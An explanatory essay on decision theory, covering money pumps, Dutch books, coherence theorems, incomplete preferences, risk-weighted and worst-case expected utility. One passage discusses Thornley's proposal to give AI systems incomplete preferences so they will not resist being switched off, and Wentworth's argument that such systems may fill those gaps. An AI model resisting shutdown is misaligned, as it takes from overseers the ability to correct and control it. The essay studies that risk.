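Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. A waiter is about to serve her a slice of mushroom. She pays a penny to have pineapple instead, a second penny to swap the pineapple for onion, and a third to swap the onion for mushroom. She now has the slice she started with and is three pence poorer. A hundred rounds of this would cost her £3. (Yudkowsky charges only for the first swap, which is enough to make her strategy dominated.)

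She can stop the losses by adopting any consistent ranking of the toppings. If she is never indifferent between two toppings, there are six such rankings, and the money pump gives her no reason to choose one over another. Yudkowsky stresses that nobody has used logic to prove that pineapple tastes better than mushroom.

The pump also depends on her failing to look ahead. Suppose she knows that the waiter will make these three offers and then stop. She can predict that if she holds the onion slice she will swap it for mushroom, so accepting onion means paying to go back to mushroom. She therefore buys the pineapple and keeps it. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) accordingly requires a money-pump argument to describe a situation in which an otherwise rational agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face.

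Even a money pump that meets this standard may not show that preferences must be transitive. The classic argument covers only cycles of strict preference, as Mongin points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (2012), and transitivity forbids other patterns too. Someone might prefer onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom but be indifferent between onion and mushroom. Her strict preferences don't form a cycle, but a seller can still exploit her. Starting with a mushroom slice, she pays a penny to switch to pineapple and another to switch to onion. Because she is indifferent between onion and mushroom, she then accepts a penny to switch back to mushroom, which leaves her with the slice she started with and one penny less. Mongin also describes a more general extension, due to Gustafsson, that replaces the three options with lotteries.

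### Dutch books

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts it. Suppose Nora has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. She considers £0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays £1.20 and gets back £1 whether or not it rains.

| | It rains | It does not rain |
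|---|---|---|
| Nora pays for the two tickets | £1.20 | £1.20 |
| The rain ticket returns | £1 | £0 |
| The no-rain ticket returns | £0 | £1 |
| Nora's result | −£0.20 | −£0.20 |

If her credences had been 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from her instead. She would have received £0.80 and paid out £1. She is safe from both schemes only if the two credences add up to 1.

Another Dutch book supports the rule for combining probabilities. Nora again thinks the probability of rain is 0.6, and that if it rains, there is a 0.7 chance that her tennis match will be cancelled. But her credence that it will rain and the match will be cancelled is only 0.2, when it should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The bookmaker sells her a ticket for £0.60 that pays £1 if it rains, and a ticket for £0.70 that pays £1 if the match is cancelled but is refunded if it doesn't rain. He also buys a ticket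 from her for £0.20 that pays £1 if it rains and the match is cancelled. If it doesn't rain, she loses £0.40. If it rains, she loses £0.10, whether or not the match is cancelled.

Yudkowsky grants that nobody should offer to buy and sell bets at the same price, since the people who accept may know something the person offering doesn't. He treats the bookmaker as shorthand for a simpler story. Someone with credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails would give up an apple for a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails, because she values that promise at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. She then gets 0.8 apples however the coin lands, and to count this as a loss we need to assume only that she likes apples.

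These arguments restrict credences. Nora could repair all of hers and still have circular tastes in pizza.

### Where the probabilities come from

Dutch books take it for granted that the agent multiplies values by some kind of weight. To show that it must, Yudkowsky appeals to the *complete class theorem* of the statistician Abraham Wald, which he admits he cannot reduce to a simple demonstration. He describes his own examples as reasons to expect such theorems rather than as proofs. A case with two states of the world gives the idea:

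| Policy | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take an umbrella | 8 | 6 |
| Take nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Take a newspaper | 2 | 6 |

The umbrella dominates the newspaper, since it is better in the rain and no worse in the dry. The newspaper never has the highest expected utility, however likely rain is. The other two policies are undominated, and which is better depends on the probability of rain, *p*. The umbrella has an expected utility of 6 + 2*p* and taking nothing has 10 − 10*p*, so the umbrella is better when *p* is above one third and taking nothing is better when *p* is below it.

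The theorem generalises this result to policies that respond to observations, provided the agent may also choose between policies at random. A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every state a positive chance. We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with its two utilities as coordinates. If no available point is higher than a given policy's point on one coordinate and at least as high on the other, we can draw a straight line through that policy's point with every available point on or below it. The slope of the line gives the probabilities.

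So an agent that avoids dominated policies behaves as if it had probabilities. This is a substantial result, but the theorem assumes the utilities in the table. It would not apply to an agent that could not rank a dry walk with an umbrella against a wet walk without one, because that agent would have no utilities to enter.

Yudkowsky's hospital example has the same limitation, because Robert's goal, the number of lives saved, already ranks every way of spending the budget. Robert is an administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget and doesn't care about money. If he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child but refuses $100,000 for a dialysis machine that saves three people, he could save more lives by moving the money. Once no such improvement is left, his choices fit a consistent price per life, even if he has never thought of one, apart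 from complications when a project is too big for the remaining budget.

### Thornley's objection

For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety cited "coherence theorems" in support of the first premise. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) examined the results they cited and found that none has that premise as its conclusion.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it does not establish the first premise |
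|---|---|---|
| The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences that obey certain axioms fit expected utility | They do not mention dominated strategies or losses |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent is open to a sure loss if its credences break the laws of probability, or if it updates them by a non-standard rule | They restrict credences and leave preferences free |
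| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that obey certain axioms have the structure of probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor losses |
| The complete class theorem | An undominated policy maximises expected utility for some probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Omohundro had offered his own argument, which he said was "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". Thornley replies that Omohundro overlooked completeness, the requirement to have a view about every pair of options, and so treated an absence of cycles as if it were transitivity. Thornley adds that Omohundro also overlooked continuity.

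Gustafsson's book uses money pumps to argue for the axioms. But Thornley points out that its arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, and that any money-pump argument needs assumptions about how the agent will choose. If there is no good money-pump argument for completeness, the other three axioms lose that support too.

### The egg and the wedding album

Thornley distinguishes indifference from what he calls a *preferential gap*. If you are indifferent between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills, adding another bill to one pot makes you prefer it. Now suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may well leave you just as undecided. If you were indifferent, the extra dollar would make you prefer the egg, so your lack of preference is a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

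Some philosophers use cases of this kind to argue that people's preferences are incomplete. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) identify the conditions of rationality that such arguments need. They conclude that the cases need not be a problem for rational choice, and arguably are one only if the underlying preferences are complete. This fits Thornley's aim of showing that an agent can have a gap and still choose sensibly.

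The money pump for completeness, which Thornley traces to Ruth Chang, uses three options. A is the egg, A-minus is the egg minus a dollar, and B is the album. You prefer A to A-minus, but you don't rank either against B.

1. You hold A, and a dealer offers you B for it. You don't prefer A to B, so you may accept.
2. The dealer then offers A-minus for B. You don't prefer B to A-minus, so you may accept again.
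3. You now have the egg and are a dollar poorer, though you could have kept the egg and the dollar.

This is a dominated strategy, and you followed it without ever choosing something you liked less than the available alternative. But your preferences didn't require you to make both trades. Keeping the egg or stopping at the album would also have been fine. Thornley suggests a policy that guarantees one of these results: never choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. Once you have given up the egg (A), the policy rules out A-minus, so you keep the album (B).

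Thornley argues that this policy can never make you choose something you like less if your strict preferences are transitive, you know which trades are coming, and you can predict your own later choices. Suppose you can take A now or go on to a choice between B and C. You go on only if at least one of B and C is no worse than A. The policy would make you act against your preferences only if you preferred B to C and it ruled out B for being worse than A, leaving you with C. But then C would also be worse than A, by transitivity, so you would not have gone on.

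One reader found a case in which following the policy leads to a bad choice. Suppose you turn down a sure £50 for a lottery ticket that seemed much better, and the ticket wins nothing. Someone then offers you £49 for it. Under the policy, you would have to keep the worthless ticket, because £49 is worse than the £50 you refused. Thornley accepted the point and restricted the policy to cases in which you have learned nothing new between the two choices. With this restriction, you can sell the ticket. You may end up with £49 when you could have had £50, but that is bad luck and doesn't show a fault in your preferences.

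### Is the dispute about words?

Several people who commented on Thornley's post thought he had shown only that the known theorems don't meet his definition of "coherence theorem". He counts a result as a coherence theorem only if it proves the whole first premise. One critic compared this to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the known ones rest on assumptions. Yudkowsky described coherence theorems more loosely, as saying that if you are not "shooting yourself in the foot" in some particular way, we can view you as having some particular kind of consistency. Many theorems fit that description.

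The critics have a point about the title, but Thornley seems right to reply that, under the looser definition, coherence theorems exist and don't support the conclusion people drew from them. One commenter tried to supply the missing proof. He argued that cycles lose money, and that where an agent has no preference, a trader can swap its goods in whichever direction completes a cycle, because the agent won't object. Combined with the complete class theorem, he claimed, this establishes the first premise. But Thornley's agent would object to the swap that completes the cycle, because its policy forbids it. The commenter also complained that a rock would do just as well as an example, since nobody can exploit something that wants nothing. Thornley answered that a rock counts as indifferent to everything, so its preferences are complete. His agent pursues things it wants but leaves some pairs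 of options unranked.

Charlie Steiner raised a better objection. An agent that remembers what it turned down, and chooses accordingly, will look from the outside as if it had complete preferences. If decision theory is about behaviour, as another commenter insisted, then the gap in the agent's preferences is only internal. Thornley conceded that after enough varied choices the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete, but replied that this could take a very long time or never happen. For example, an agent that has chosen the egg over the album must now choose the egg over a damaged album. But it may still have no preference between the egg and an album with $10 tucked inside, and an observer could see this in its choices.

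He also denied that the argument is only about behaviour. Whether someone is wasting money depends on what counts for her as the same outcome, as it did with the man who paid to swap his apple for an orange, then a pear, then the apple again. To predict whether she will stop paying, we have to say what her preferences are about. Once we have said that, gaps in her preferences can show up in her behaviour just as cycles can.

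### Does a refused option still count?

Gustafsson knew that the simple pump leaves the agent a way out. He has a second pump, in which the agent's preferences force the loss at every step, and it rests on a principle he calls *Decision-Tree Separability*. Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, so options it gave up earlier are irrelevant. From this he argues as follows:

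1. When you hold B and can have A-minus, choosing A-minus is not irrational, because you don't prefer B.
2. Giving up A for B and then B for A-minus is an irrational sequence, because you could have kept A.
3. An irrational sequence contains at least one irrational choice.
4. So the irrational choice was the first one, giving up A.

This yields a general requirement to keep A rather than go on to a choice between A-minus and B, and Gustafsson uses this requirement to build the second pump. He has also replied to Thornley directly, writing that the agent has no reason to rule out A-minus at the second choice, because nothing then available dominates it and A's earlier availability should not matter.

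This argument has some force. Two people with the same tastes, each choosing between the album and the egg-minus-a-dollar, seem to have the same reasons whatever they refused an hour ago. But separability only makes A-minus and B both permissible, and an agent that has to pick one can as reasonably use its memory as toss a coin. Gustafsson therefore has to say that giving up A was irrational even for someone who will go on to choose B and lose nothing. One commenter used an example to show how odd this is. If you have no preference between apples and bananas, the requirement means you must take a banana now rather than go on to a choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana, even though you could go on and take the apple.

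Separability is even harder to defend as a prediction. Omohundro's version of the argument would need advanced machines to ignore what they have already refused when they choose. A machine with a memory can take its past refusals into account, and it has good reason to if its preferences have gaps.

### Agents as committees

John Wentworth, another writer on AI safety, had already defended incomplete preferences on different grounds. His *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a committee of two that orders pizza and changes its order only by unanimous vote. One member prefers pepperoni and the other prefers mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever it already has. No single utility function describes the committee, but nobody can pump money out of it. Wentworth argued that a large enough committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of possibilities. He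 thought that financial markets work this way, since traders never spontaneously vote to redistribute their wealth, and suggested that human minds might too.

Four years later he changed his mind. Nate Soares had put an objection to him in a conversation that Soares wrote up as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, and Wentworth and a co-author developed it in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They imagine two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto any swap. Three of the toppings have these utilities:

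| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They therefore sign a contract before any offers arrive. Under it, John gives up his veto with some probability, and David does the same with his. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before.

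Suppose the pair would end up with mushroom 40% of the time without the contract, and pepperoni and anchovy 30% each. A contract that moves ten percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni changes this to 30% mushroom, 40% pepperoni and 30% anchovy. Each of them gains 0.1 in expected utility. If they give up both vetoes, the pair has a complete ranking of pepperoni, then anchovy, then mushroom. Wentworth and his co-author conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them.

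The contract brings a gain only because John and David judge each swap as if it were the last. Had they known that an offer of pepperoni would follow the anchovy, they could have accepted both swaps without a contract. Thornley had noticed that the veto rule, which protects an agent from trading A for B and then B for A-minus, also stops it from trading A for B and then B for something better than A. *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that its committee is oddly inconsistent, since the members ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. This would make sense if a far-sighted designer, or evolution, had set the preferences of a short-sighted agent. The contract may also fail if the members disagree about which offers are likely.

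Real agents rarely know exactly which offers are coming, which somewhat weakens Thornley's argument. Take an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. It may start by choosing C over A, then pay a penny for B and another for A, and end up two pence poorer than if it had chosen A at the start, as it would have done had it foreseen the offers. Thornley said he had become less sure that one should assume such foresight when making predictions about advanced AI, and that the example might be a reason to expect transitive preferences after all. But an agent with complete preferences can also lose out through ignorance, since it may turn down A because it expects something better and then find that everything left is worse.

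In the same discussion, a commenter proposed a weaker theorem. An agent with transitive but incomplete preferences would behave as if it had picked one utility function at random from a set before the game began and then maximised it. The agent would prefer A to B only when every function in the set ranked A higher. Thornley replied that this roughly matched a result already in the literature. Such an agent could have several final goals and no fixed rate for trading one off against another. If Thornley is right about money pumps, the threat of exploitation gives the agent no reason to adopt such a rate.

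The question matters for AI safety. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proposes training AI systems to have incomplete preferences, in the hope that they will be useful but won't resist being switched off. Wentworth's later argument challenges this proposal, because a system that gains by filling the gaps in its preferences may fill them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives another reason to allow gaps. Developers usually collect data on human values by making people choose between two answers, with no option to call them incomparable, and this can make a fully rational person look less than rational. The paper concludes that when a person has several competing utilities, a model of an AI assisting that person must abandon completeness and score outcomes with a list of numbers instead of one.

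### Bales on what the argument predicts

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales examines Omohundro's version of the argument, which is a prediction about machines. He divides it into three claims and rejects them all: that money pumps support every axiom, that advanced AI will avoid being exploitable, and that knowing this would help us predict what it will do.

Bales disagrees with Thornley about where the first claim fails. He suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model behaviour, though he doesn't argue the point. His objection concerns continuity, for which nobody has found a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but won't exchange B for any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Bales shows that, given one further assumption, such an agent would pay the same small price, perhaps a penny,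 to avoid a 10%, a 0.1% or a one-in-a-trillion chance of C. This may be foolish, but it doesn't guarantee the agent a loss. An AI that regarded infinite suffering as infinitely bad might well behave this way.

On the second claim, Bales accepts that developers will work hard to make AI competent, and that being exploitable is a kind of incompetence. But companies are also under competitive pressure to be competent, and many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards still vote this way, presumably because nobody is in a position to make the sequence of offers that would exploit them. Someone who wants to take advantage of a company or a machine can usually lie to it, threaten it or learn more about the stock market than it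 knows, and consistent preferences don't protect against any of these.

Consistency also has drawbacks. Exact expected utility calculations become intractable when an agent distinguishes too many states of the world, and effort spent on removing cycles from its preferences could have gone into something more useful. A machine might even have a reason to keep its cyclic preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor. A consistent successor must lack one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C instead. It would then pay to exchange C for A, which the original machine considers a change for the worse.

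Bales still thinks that the threat of exploitation will push advanced AI towards maximising expected utility, most strongly in situations that it meets often and where somebody might exploit it. This weaker prediction seems right, because a trader that loses a penny a second to a simple cycle of trades will not last, though a departure from expected utility that loses it no money may persist indefinitely.

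His third objection is the most relevant to an agent's goals. Any behaviour maximises *some* utility function, so even if we knew that a machine would maximise expected utility, we could predict very little without knowing something about its utility function. Bales therefore suggests that asking what goals advanced AI is likely to have may be more useful than asking whether it will maximise expected utility.

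## Ideals of rationality that drop an axiom

Thornley's agent violates an axiom of expected utility theory and still avoids exploitation. Some philosophers and economists go further and claim that even a perfectly rational agent may violate one. They have built rival theories that keep most of expected utility theory but drop completeness, so that the agent can leave options unranked, or independence, so that it can care about risk or about not knowing the odds. These theories change how an agent gets from its goals to its choices, but they don't specify which goals it should have.

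### Leaving options unranked

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of expected utility theory for agents that cannot compare every pair of options. He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Like the others, it fails to describe real people, but he found it hard to accept even as a standard. In one of his examples, a person prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the lottery if the odds are reversed. She won't name the exact odds at which she would switch.

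In the representation theorem, that switching point measures utility. If tea has a utility of 1 and coffee 0, then cocoa has a utility somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75, but her preferences don't determine where. Aumann showed that some utility function still gives X a higher expected utility than Y whenever such a person prefers X to Y, though X can also have the higher expected utility without her preferring it.

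A set of functions describes her better than any single one. Dubra, Maacheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that preferences which satisfy the other standard axioms have a *multi-utility representation*, a set U of utility functions such that:

X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) for every function u in U.

Suppose the cocoa drinker's set contains a function for every value of cocoa from 0.3 to 0.7. She prefers an 80% chance of tea to cocoa because every function ranks it higher. She has a preferential gap between cocoa and a 50% chance of tea, because the functions disagree about which is better. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, extends this idea to plans whose consequences are quantum effects, using a family of pairs, each consisting of a probability distribution and a quantum state.

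When the functions disagree, Aumann's rule permits any option unless she prefers some other available option to it. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which permits an option only if at least one function in the set ranks it best. Suppose one function gives a beach holiday 10, a city holiday 4 and a mountain holiday 0, and the other gives them 0, 4 and 10. Aumann's rule permits the city, but Levi's forbids it. Levi's rule seems right here, since tossing a coin between the beach and the mountains has an expected utility of 5 on both functions, compared with the city's 4. But if the city scored 9 on both, Levi's rule would still forbid it, unless the set also contained functions between the two.

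The best examples of gaps are serious choices, such as that of the young man Sartre described, who had to choose between staying with his ailing mother and joining the Free French. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several views of such cases. On the first, either one option is better or they are exactly equal, but the young man can't tell which. He can then assign probabilities to the possible values and maximise expected utility. On the other views, it is vague which option is better, or the options cannot be compared at all, or they are "on a par", a relation Ruth Chang proposed in addition to better, worse and equal. The ideal agent must have complete preferences only if the first view is right and the agent can find out what the young man could not. On the other views, a gap could remain however much the agent learned and reflected.

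A compromise is to require only that a rational agent *could* fill the gaps in its preferences without giving up any it already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jane, an electrician who has never considered whether she would rather be a singer or an astronaut. She could form a preference and satisfy all the axioms. Warren Quinn's "self-torturer" fails the requirement because his preferences form a cycle, which adding more preferences can't break. He wears a device with settings from 0 (painless) to 1,000 (agony), and he gets $10,000 each time he turns it up by one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000.

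### Allais's choices and Buchak's theory of risk

Independence faces its best-known counterexample in Allais's pair of choices. A dealer will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the four lotteries pay as follows:

| Lottery | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $5 million | $0 | $0 |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L3 | $5 million | $0 | $1 million |
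| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer L1 to L2, because an 11% chance of winning is hardly better than a 10% chance and the prize in L1 is much bigger. Most also prefer L4 to L3, because L4 makes them millionaires for certain. No utility function fits both preferences. If L1 has a higher expected utility than L2, then:

0.10u($5m) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1m) + 0.89u($0)

Subtracting 0.89u($0) from both sides leaves:

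0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1m)

If L4 has a higher expected utility than L3, then:

u($1m) > 0.89u($1m) + 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0)

Subtracting 0.89u($1m) from both sides leaves:

0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0)

This contradicts the earlier result, whatever the three utilities are. The table shows that tickets 12 to 100 pay the same for both lotteries in each pair, so under independence they should not affect your choice. On the remaining eleven tickets, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 is identical to L4.

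Savage thought people with these preferences were making a mistake. Other defenders of expected utility describe the outcomes differently. They say getting nothing on ticket 11 is worse in L3 than in L1, because in L3 you also regret turning down a certain million. This is a good defence of somebody who would feel that regret. But a person could have the same preferences when choosing for a charity that will never learn what the options were, and then there is no regret to add to the outcome.

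Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argues that the preferences are rational as they stand. She compares two people who would both rather have $50 than an even chance of $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob gets as much out of the second $50 as the first, but would rather be sure of something than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory has to treat both as valuing extra money less and less, which isn't true of Bob.

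It also has strange consequences at higher stakes. Buchak cites Matthew Rabin's theorem about people who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, no matter how rich they are. If they maximise expected utility and extra money never becomes more valuable to them as they get richer, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all.

Buchak's alternative is *risk-weighted expected utility*. For a gamble that yields a better outcome y with probability p and otherwise a worse outcome x, the formula is:

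REU = u(x) + r(p)[u(y) − u(x)]

The agent starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of getting the improvement and r is her *risk function*. This function never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p² and the agent values every dollar equally, an even chance of $100 is worth only $25 to her. With more than two outcomes, she adds each step up from the worst outcome, weighted by r of the chance of doing at least that well.

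Suppose Nora's utilities for $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, and her risk function is p²:

| Lottery | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 |
| L2 | 0.11 × 1 = 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| L3 | 0.99 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| L4 | 1 | 1 |

She would choose L1 and L3 by expected utility, but she chooses L1 and L4 by Buchak's formula, as most people do. Reducing her chance of a million from 100% to 99% lowers the score by about 0.02, nearly ten times as much as reducing the chance from 11% to 10%. This pattern depends on her utilities as well as the risk function. If $5 million were five times as good as $1 million to her, L3 would score 1.0201 and she would choose it over L4.

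Buchak says that the risk function is neither a belief nor a desire. Two people can agree about the odds and about how good each outcome is, but disagree about whether a secure minimum is worth more than a chance of something much better. In her view, either position can be rational, just as people can rationally want different things. But a rational person never considers a gamble worse because a good outcome has become more probable.

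The theory also has a natural limit. Easwaran's *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026) explains Buchak's idea as the requirement that every possible improvement should count for something, though not necessarily in proportion to its probability. An agent who looks only at the worst outcome of each gamble violates this requirement by ignoring all other improvements. Easwaran extends the theory so that she can give the worst outcome infinite weight but still count the other outcomes when two gambles have equally bad worst outcomes.

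A more troubling objection is that the prizes in Allais's lotteries are not final outcomes. A million dollars can lead to a happy life or a miserable one, so L4 doesn't guarantee Nora anything she ultimately cares about. Buchak's formula stops favouring the safe option on at least one natural way of filling in the rest of Nora's life. The difficulty seems serious because the theory's appeal came largely from the certainty of the million. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) responds to criticism of how the theory handles the Allais preferences.

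### Ellsberg's urn and worst-case expected utility

Allais's agent knows all the odds, but in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which the agent doesn't. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You bet on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn and win $100 if you are right. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

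No single set of credences fits both choices. Preferring red to black means you think black has a probability below one third, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means you think black is more likely than red, and so has a probability above one third. The choices also violate Savage's version of independence, because the two pairs of bets differ only in whether yellow wins, and within each pair yellow pays the same on both bets.

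One response is to represent a person's opinion by a set of credence functions instead of one. In this case the set contains every function that gives red a probability of one third, so black can have any probability from 0 to two thirds. The rule of *worst-case expected utility*, which economists call maxmin expected utility, values each act at the lowest expected utility that any function in the set P gives it:

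V(a) = the minimum of EU(a) over all p in P

If winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, the bets have these values:

| Winning colours | Probability of winning | Worst-case expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

This gives the common preferences, but by very pessimistic reasoning. The agent values the bet on black as if the urn contained no black balls, and the bet on "red or yellow" as if it contained no yellow ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a milder rule that averages the worst case with the agent's best estimate. If she weights them equally and her best estimate is 30 balls of each colour, black is worth 1/6 and "red or yellow" is worth 1/2, so she still prefers the bets with known odds.

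The worst-case rule allows choices that no single probability could justify, but it doesn't allow everything. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *What were you thinking?*, imagine a fund manager who must invest without knowing which of two long-run effects global warming will have. One asset pays 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, another pays 0 and 1, and a third pays 0.4 in both. Whatever probability she gives the first case, one of the risky assets has an expected payoff of at least 0.5, so maximizing expected utility never leads her to choose the third. If she considers every probability from 0.4 to 0.6, all three assets have a worst-case value of 0.4, so the rule allows her to choose the safe one. Gilboa and Samuelson also prove a general test for whether any set of probabilities could justify a person's valuations under this rule, which a sceptic can use to show that a manager's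 valuations are inconsistent.

Sets of credences also cause trouble with learning. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin and includes in her set every possible opinion about its weighting. After it lands heads a thousand times, most of these opinions will make heads very likely on the next toss. But however many times the coin is tossed, the set includes some opinions so stubborn that the results barely change them. Her probabilities for heads therefore still range from 0 to 1, and under the worst-case rule she will never pay anything for a bet on heads. In *Bayesian Variations*, Vallinder (2018) argues that this problem is much more general than people had realised. Excluding the stubborn opinions would solve it, but she has no evidence against them, and the purpose of using a set was to avoid going beyond the evidence.

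### Sequences of choices

The standard reply to people who reject independence is that they do badly when they have to make several choices in a row. Gustafsson, in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, describes the usual argument as showing that anyone who violates independence would have to act against her own preferences in some sequence. Nora, with the utilities and risk function she had above, gets into trouble as follows:

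1. Before the draw, the dealer offers her $999,000 to walk away.
2. If she refuses, he draws a ticket. If it is between 12 and 100, she gets $1 million.
3. If it is between 1 and 11, he tells her so, but not which ticket it is. She can then take $1 million, or a gamble that pays $5 million on tickets 1 to 10 and nothing on ticket 11.

At the third step the gamble has a ten in eleven chance of paying off. Its risk-weighted value is (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so Nora would prefer it to the million. She can foresee this, so refusing the $999,000 amounts to choosing L3, which she values at 0.9901. She therefore takes the $999,000, as long as it is worth more than that to her, which seems safe to assume. But if she had refused it and then taken the million at the third step, she would have had $1,000 more whichever ticket came up.

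Some people with Allais's preferences would take the million at the third step, so exploiting them requires a different sequence, in which tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing. Before the draw they want L1, but they know they will take the sure million if a low ticket comes up, which gives them L2. So they will pay the dealer to fix the gamble in advance, though they could have had it for free.

The usual answer, which *Money-Pump Arguments* lists among the influential objections to such reasoning, is that a rational agent can make a plan and stick to it. Nora can decide before the draw to refuse the $999,000 and never gamble. If she keeps to this plan, she gets her million. But if the dealer announces a low ticket, she will want to gamble, and keeping to the plan means turning down something she now prefers because of 89 tickets that can no longer come up. Gustafsson rejects this solution, which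 fits his principle that only the options still available matter.

Thornley's agent also relied on its past, but only to choose between options that it didn't rank. Nora has to choose the option she likes less, which is much harder to defend. Her best defence is to deny that she likes it less. If she evaluates a whole plan, from before the draw to the end, then applying the formula afresh at the third step misrepresents her preferences, and she has no temptation to resist. The sequence therefore refutes someone who rejects independence only if she also reconsiders everything from scratch at each step. An ideally rational agent would presumably be good at committing herself to a plan instead.

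### Reasoners with limited time

All these theories, like expected utility, describe an agent that can calculate without limit. Dropping an axiom doesn't necessarily reduce the calculation required. For example, the worst-case rule may require a separate average for each credence function in a set, while expected utility requires only one.

*Objections to the VNM utility theorem, part 2* (2013) argues that a lack of time can make preferences incomplete. Someone may have a utility function and want to maximise its expected value, but not know the probabilities or have time to find them out. She could make up some numbers, but using them would be little better than following her intuition.

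Experiments suggest that many preferences don't exist until somebody asks about them. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, describes a study in which students chose between a job paying $31,500 with 15 days' holiday and one paying $36,500 with 5 days. Most chose the higher salary. But when they were later asked what salary would make a job with 5 days' holiday as good as the first job, most named a figure above $36,500, which implies that the higher-paid job was the worse one. Researchers have found such reversals in many settings, including real bets. Kim concludes that people often construct their preferences for the problem in front of them, and that a theory of rationality should cover how they do this as well as whether the results are consistent.

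He also objects to the ideal of having a single consistent set of preferences for every possible decision. Anything could matter to some decision, even owning a donkey in a blue hat, which might be a lottery prize. A person would therefore need preferences about complete descriptions of the world, down to the position of every particle, and nobody can grasp such a description. If people are required to do only what they can do, they aren't required to have these preferences. Kim compares the demand to asking people to rank dog alarms that are too high-pitched for humans to hear by how startling they sound, and insisting that the ranking be transitive.

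The ideal is still useful even though nobody can meet it. Nobody can play perfect chess either, but a move that loses by force is still a mistake, and players can often find out that it was. Similarly, Nora can discover that her credences in rain and no rain add up to 1.2, and correct them, without having a credence about everything else. The ideal helps much less with deciding how to use limited time. Nora could take the drawbacks of further thinking into account, as she does with gathering information, but working out how much thought a decision deserves also takes thought, and at some point she has to stop without having calculated whether she should.

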